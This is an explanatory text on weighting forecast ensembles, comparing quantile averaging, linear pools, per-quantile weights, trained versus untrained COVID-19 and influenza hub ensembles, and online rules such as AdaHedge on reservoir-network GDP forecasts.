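On the wind data, the methods that fitted a shift had the largest bias in the test period, even though they had the best CRPS for two kinds of network. Gusts were somewhat weaker on average in the test data than in the validation data, so the fitted shift was partly out of date.

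### The later test on twelve datasets

The 2022 study recommended quantile averaging, describing it as often superior. A later version, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), is more cautious. It covers 12 datasets: the wind data, the two simulations and nine standard machine-learning datasets with between 308 and 45,730 cases. It also uses seven methods to create ensembles. Some train several networks, for example on random resamples of the data. Others train one network and make repeated forecasts with random changes to it, such as switching off some of its units.

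All the combination rules again improved on the average network, but none was best in every case. The linear pool and plain quantile averaging won about equally often for the normal and polynomial networks. For histogram networks, quantile averaging won in about three cases out of four, so the usual practice of averaging their bin probabilities is a poor default.

The pool did better when the members were overconfident, meaning that their 90% intervals contained the outcome less than 90% of the time. Quantile averaging did better when the members were calibrated or their intervals were too wide. Among all five methods, including the corrected versions of quantile averaging, the pool was usually either the best or the worst.

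The Boston house-price dataset has only 506 cases, and networks with normal or polynomial output were strongly overconfident when trained on resamples of it. The pooled forecasts were calibrated and had the best CRPS, while quantile averaging corrected only a little of the overconfidence.

The other dataset, Kin8nm, has 8,192 cases. The researchers trained a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each of its parameters, and drew ensemble members from it. Members with normal output were overconfident here too. Averaging their quantiles produced calibrated forecasts, while pooling produced forecasts that were too wide. The variance calculation predicts this result when members are mildly overconfident. Averaging reduces the error of the mean, so a forecast width that was slightly too narrow for one member can be about right for the ensemble.

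Quantile averaging won more often on the larger datasets, probably largely because networks trained on little data are often overconfident. A forecaster can check for overconfidence on validation data before choosing a rule, and this check takes far less data than fitting ten weights.

The version with both a shift and a scale performed best most often, especially on larger datasets and for ensembles made from a single trained network. It is riskier when validation data are scarce. The Boston example had only about 91 validation cases, and the fitted correction narrowed the intervals even though the normal and polynomial forecasts were already overconfident. It had the worst CRPS of the quantile-averaging methods.

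Combining two networks achieved almost half of the possible improvement, and combining eight achieved about 90%. Schulz and colleagues suggest using about 10 members. They prefer quantile averaging only when the members are copies of one model trained on the same kind of data. If the members use different models or information, two peaks may usefully describe two possible scenarios, and the linear pool preserves them.

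### Separate weights for members and quantiles

Fakoor and colleagues studied pools of different models and let the weights vary much more. In their simplest method, each member has one weight. A more flexible version has a separate weight for each member at each quantile level. In the most flexible version, any quantile from any member can contribute to each combined quantile. For example, if a member's forecasts are too wide, its 85% quantile might help to predict the 90% quantile.

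The study used six members and 99 quantile levels, so its three versions have 6, 594 and 58,806 weights. A neural network can also set the weights separately for each case, based on the inputs. The most flexible version of this method is called deep quantile aggregation.

Using separate weights at each quantile level can put the combined quantiles in the wrong order. Suppose member A has 80% and 90% quantiles of 100 and 104, and member B has 110 and 115. If B gets all the weight at the 80% level and A gets all of it at the 90% level, the combined 80% quantile is 110 and the combined 90% quantile is only 104. Fakoor and colleagues penalise such crossings during fitting and sort the quantiles afterwards. They proved that sorting never increases the total quantile loss.

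The comparison used 34 datasets, with weights fitted to predictions for cases the members had not been trained on. The members were three neural networks, two kinds of random forest and a boosted-tree model. Deep quantile aggregation had the lowest average loss, ahead of the plain quantile average, the median and every individual member. Linear quantile regression on the members' forecasts came closest, but its loss was up to 50% higher on some datasets and never clearly lower.

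More flexible weights generally did better, and the gains were largest on datasets where the models could explain most of the variation in outcomes. The simple methods were competitive on noisier datasets, which matches Elliott's result for point forecasts.

The plain quantile average also tended to be too wide. Its 80% intervals usually contained the outcome more than 80% of the time and were longer than those from deep quantile aggregation. This is expected when members are reasonably calibrated but disagree, since quantile averaging then overstates the variance by D. The plain average therefore had a weakness besides its equal weights, and a common scale might have removed part of its disadvantage, but the study did not include that comparison.

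These results are compatible with the case for equal weights in deep ensembles. A random forest and a neural network can have different strengths that persist from one case to the next, whereas two copies of a network differ mostly by chance. Fakoor and colleagues also split each dataset at random, so the fitting and test cases came from the same distribution. Forecasters face a harder test because they fit weights to the past and apply them to the future. But separate weights for each member and quantile also did well in the time-series comparison by Bosch and colleagues.

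Even flexible weights do not guarantee calibration. The 80% intervals from deep quantile aggregation covered about 80% of outcomes on average, but not on every dataset. Conformal prediction corrected this by widening or narrowing the intervals according to how far held-out outcomes fell outside or inside them. The corrected intervals covered at least 80% of outcomes on all 34 datasets. Most became up to 30% longer, and none more than 75% longer.

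Recent work on weather and electricity also suggests that averaging helps and that very detailed weights should be used with caution. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) forecasts the distribution of hourly electricity prices in Germany and Spain over three years. In both markets, the methods with the lowest CRPS averaged several forecasts.

*Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) blends an AI weather model with two conventional ones, using weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast is. The researchers first found the weights that minimised mean squared error separately at each horizon up to 240 hours. These varied greatly from one hour to the next, partly because the models' biases follow a daily cycle and partly because of random noise. To reduce overfitting, the researchers replaced them with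 straight lines between 11 points spaced 24 hours apart. This removes much of the noise, but the weights can no longer reflect any real advantage that a model has at particular times of day.

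## Whether past accuracy is a guide to future weights

Smoothing the weights, as the weather researchers did, removes noise but doesn't help if the models' relative accuracy later changes. Anyone who fits weights to past errors assumes that the models that did well before will do well again. More data bring the fitted weights closer to the optimal ones if that assumption holds, but otherwise old data pull them towards out-of-date values, and even perfectly estimated weights can do worse than equal ones.

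### When the better member switches

Take the earlier example of two members with error variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 0.5. Suppose that member A is the better one for 60 periods, and that A and B then swap variances for another 60. The optimal weight on A is 0.75 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. With a weight of w on A, the combination's mean squared error is

0.875 + 2(w − w*)²

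where w* is the optimal weight at the time. The plain average has an error of 1.000 throughout. A forecaster who knows the weight of 0.75 exactly, and keeps it, has an error of 0.875 before the switch and 1.375 after it. The loss from outdated weights is three times the gain from correct ones, so this forecaster needs the weights to be right three quarters of the time just to match the plain average.

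In practice the forecaster would refit the weights every period. The table gives the expected mean squared error for three choices of training window, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Forecast | Plain average | All past data | Last 20 periods | Last 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the switch | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| First after the switch | 1.000 | 1.390 | 1.424 | 1.484 |
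| 10 periods later | 1.000 | 1.257 | 1.060 | 0.984 |
| 20 periods later | 1.000 | 1.170 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| 50 periods later | 1.000 | 1.034 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| Average of forecasts 21 to 120 | 1.000 | 1.045 | 0.961 | 1.005 |

Weights fitted to all past data perform best before the switch but recover from it very slowly. The 10-period window recovers fastest, but its estimation error is so large that it hardly beats equal weights even when nothing is changing. The 20-period window is the best compromise here.

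The best window depends on the rate of change. If the members kept swapping places at regular intervals, the 20-period window would beat the plain average only if the swaps were at least about 49 periods apart, which is more than 12 years of quarterly forecasts. The 10-period window would need them to be about 132 periods apart. A forecaster rarely knows in advance how long it will be until the next swap.

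### Forecasts of COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested ways of weighting the teams while the pandemic was going on. The teams used statistical models, equations for how a disease spreads, and other methods. The other disease studies below cover broadly similar mixes of methods, so all of these studies are better evidence about varied pools than about copies of one neural network.

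The teams submitted quantiles, and the hub's untrained ensemble took the median of the members' quantiles at each level, treating all members equally. The trained ensembles gave member i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−θrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θrⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the member's recent weighted interval score relative to that of a baseline that projects the latest count forward. The weighted interval score is twice the average quantile loss over the submitted levels, so it approximates the CRPS. The weights are equal when θ is 0. At θ = 5, a member with a relative score of 0.6 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with 0.9. Each week, the researchers set θ to the value that would have worked best over the training window.

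From July 2020 to April 2021, while the researchers were developing the methods, the trained ensembles beat the untrained median for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the settings at the ten best members and a 12-week window, and tested the ensembles on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better for deaths, but they did much worse for cases. The weighted mean's average score for cases was about 2,005 higher than the untrained median's, and the weighted median's was about 2,387 higher.

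The case forecasts show how recent accuracy can mislead. In July 2021, only one member, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as its accuracy fell sharply. Much the same happened with another member in the Omicron wave.

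Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because a rise or fall in cases gives several weeks' warning. The ensemble members that used this information did well consistently, so their past scores were a good guide. Ray and colleagues think many of the forecasters with the best recent scores for cases were just extending the current trend, which works until the trend turns. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that case forecasts generally did worst when case numbers were changing fast.

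Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week. For both cases and deaths, these changed so much that one week's best weights were a poor guide to the next week's. A forecaster might therefore not have been able to close the large gap between these weights and the real-time ones.

Shortening the window has a further drawback for forecasts made several weeks ahead, because the outcome of a four-week forecast isn't known until four weeks later. A four-week window therefore includes only one week of four-week forecasts that can be scored. In the development period, windows of 8 to 12 weeks did slightly better than 4 weeks or the full history.

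Limiting each member's weight helped more than changing the window. In a later analysis, a cap of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks. The hub adopted a cap of 0.3 in January 2022. But the researchers chose the cap with hindsight.

In Europe, the same trained ensembles did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so the "top ten" often left a country with only a few members, and unstable accuracy may not be the main reason for the worse results. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found that using the median instead of the mean mattered more than how they weighted the members.

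### Three influenza seasons

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the same weighting formula, with the cap of 0.3, to forecasts of US hospital admissions for influenza. The pool had 26 to 37 models, depending on the season. The researchers tried training windows of two, four and six weeks, and combined the weighted forecasts by median or mean. The table gives each trained ensemble's weighted interval score divided by that of the untrained median, so a figure below 1 means the trained ensemble did better.

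| Trained ensemble | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
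| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

At least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median in every column, but it wasn't always the same one. The six-week median beat the untrained median by 3% to 9% both nationally and for the states in the first two seasons, but did worse at both levels in 2024–25. The ranking also depended on the metric. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, the untrained median's 95% ranges contained 81% of outcomes, which was closer to 95% than any trained ensemble's coverage.

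Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows did better in 2024–25 because admissions changed rapidly and had several peaks. We would expect this from the two-member example, but the explanation came after the results were known. Short windows also did better for the states in 2022–23, and a forecaster choosing a window in the autumn doesn't know how many peaks the winter will have.

Choosing the best of six ensembles after each season makes training look better than it is. Suppose all six were as good as the untrained median in the long run, and each had an independent, even chance of beating it in a given comparison. At least one would beat it 63 times out of 64, and all six columns would have at least one winner 91% of the time. If luck moved each score by about 5%, the best of the six would appear to be 6% better on average. The real ensembles share members, so their luck is correlated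 and the effect is smaller, but one would expect luck to produce a different winner each season.

The best ensemble in each column of the table beat the untrained median by 9% on average, but a forecaster could have identified it only in hindsight. A forecaster who used the previous season's winner would have had relative scores of 1.11 and 1.08 for the national forecasts and 0.97 and 1.04 for the states, which is 5% worse than the untrained median on average. This result depends partly on a near-tie in the first national season, which the four-week median won with a score of 2,502 to the six-week median's 2,503. Had the six-week median won, the forecaster's average would have been about the same as the untrained median's.

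Training may still bring a small real gain. Using the two-week or six-week median throughout would have given results 2% or 3% better on average than the untrained median, although nobody had a reason to pick those two beforehand. The trained means were much riskier, with scores more than three times the untrained median's in two cases. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the untrained median may be the better choice until a trained ensemble does well more consistently.

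Influenza forecasters also can't easily build up a longer record, because the models in the pool change from year to year. The researchers therefore fitted the weights from scratch each season and had to wait several weeks for enough outcomes to use.

### Weights learned from simulated epidemics

If real outbreaks provide too little data, a forecaster could fit the weights to simulated ones. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) did this with 324 outbreaks from a computer model that follows individual people. They varied four features of the disease, such as how often it becomes severe, and used four patterns of how much people move around. They fitted the weights for a pool of 14 forecasting models to a random half of the outbreaks.

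Their most successful weighting method on the simulated data was an adaptive one, which changes the weights according to the effective reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect). For each of five ranges of this number, it uses the five models with the best average ranks in the training outbreaks, weighted by the inverse of those ranks. This assumes only that each model is good at the same stage of every epidemic, not that one model is always best. On the simulated outbreaks, the method had the best average rank for the weighted interval score, closely followed by the plain median.

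The researchers then forecast hospital numbers for COVID-19 in five countries in 2020. They refitted the individual models to the real data but left the ensemble weights unchanged. The table gives average ranks among all the models and ensembles, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Ensemble | Point error, 7 days | Interval score, 7 days | Point error, 14 days | Interval score, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
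| Plain median | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Fixed weights fitted to the interval score | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Plain mean | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The median was best on three of the four measures. At 14 days, its average percentage error was 27%, compared with 56% for the adaptive weights.

Estimation error is unlikely to be the cause. On the simulated data, the adaptive method got worse only when the researchers used less than about 15% of the training outbreaks. More likely, the models' relative accuracy was different in real epidemics. One autoregressive model had the best average interval-score rank on the simulated outbreaks at 14 days, 0.29 compared with 0.56 for a simple baseline. On the real data it was barely better than the baseline, at 0.45 compared with 0.46.

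The plain mean also treats the members equally, but it did badly on the real data. Much of the median's success here and in the COVID-19 hubs therefore comes from its resistance to extreme forecasts, and only part from avoiding fitted weights. The test was small, covering only five countries in the first year of one pandemic, and the adaptive ensemble had a slightly better interval score than the median in Sweden.

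### Updating the weights as errors arrive

Frutos and colleagues recommend more research on methods that start from equal weights and adjust them gradually. Computer scientists call this online weighting. *From Many Models, One*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, tests several of these methods on neural-network forecasts of US economic growth.

The simplest rule, Follow-the-Leader, gives all the weight to the member with the lowest total loss so far. Hedge is a smoother version, which gives member i the weight

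wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the member's total loss so far and η is the learning rate. If two members have total losses of 10 and 12, a learning rate of 0.5 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A rate of zero gives equal weights, and a very high rate gives almost all the weight to the leader.

A third rule, AdaHedge, sets the learning rate from the data. After each outcome it compares the members' weighted average loss with

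−(1/η) log Σ wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is member i's latest loss. This quantity is never above the weighted average, and the gap between the two is larger when members with substantial weight have very different losses. AdaHedge adds up the gaps and sets η to log(K) divided by their total, for K members. The learning rate therefore falls as the gaps accumulate, which makes the rule more cautious.

These rules have guaranteed limits on how far their total loss can exceed that of the best single member. AdaHedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it is weak for a large pool and a short record. With 1,000 members, 48 forecasts and losses between 0 and 1, it allows an excess of about 0.6 per forecast. The paper also proves bounds for Follow-the-Leader and one version of Hedge that don't grow with the number of forecasts, but these hold only if each member's expected loss stays constant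 over time.

Matching the best single member can also be too modest an aim. In the two-member example, the mean error over the 120 periods is 1.5 for each member and 1.0 for the plain average. Follow-the-Leader would typically stay with A for almost the whole second half, because A's lead from the first 60 periods would take about 60 more periods to disappear.

For the test on real data, the researchers used echo state networks, also called reservoir networks. Most of the parameters in such a network are random and never trained. Only the final step, which turns the network's internal state into a forecast, is fitted to data. Each pool had 1,000 networks, with the parameters fixed before the test. The networks forecast quarterly GDP growth from 2008 to 2019 using 33 monthly and daily indicators. The 16 set-ups covered four network designs and four ways of varying the pool's members.

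AdaHedge had a lower mean squared error than equal weights in all 16 set-ups, by 19% to 42%. Follow-the-Leader did so in 14. Weights based on each network's errors over the last four quarters improved on equal weights by less than 5%. Equal weights were a weak benchmark in this test, since a simple autoregression beat them in 12 set-ups. AdaHedge beat the autoregression in all 16.

AdaHedge moved away from equal weights much faster in some set-ups than in others. In one, the weights stayed very close to equal until the second quarter of 2010, more than two years into the test, and the ranking that then emerged kept changing. In another, five networks had over 80% of the weight and the top one had more than 30% by early 2009. The two set-ups had similar final errors.

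In four of the set-ups, the networks differed only in their random parameters, so a forecaster had no reason beforehand to prefer one to another. AdaHedge still beat equal weights by 19% to 24%. In a reservoir network, a poor random draw stays in place, so the network's past errors are a better guide to its future errors than they would be in an ordinary deep ensemble. Training an ordinary ensemble adjusts all the parameters and tends to leave the copies similarly accurate, so this result doesn't contradict the case for weighting them equally.

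The researchers repeated the test with 100 new sets of networks for each set-up. AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader both had lower average errors than equal weights in all 16 set-ups, so their advantage is not due to a lucky draw of networks. But every repetition used the same 48 quarters, which began with the financial crisis. Networks that handled the crisis well could have built up a lead in total loss that lasted for years, and a test period with a later crisis might have favoured different rules.
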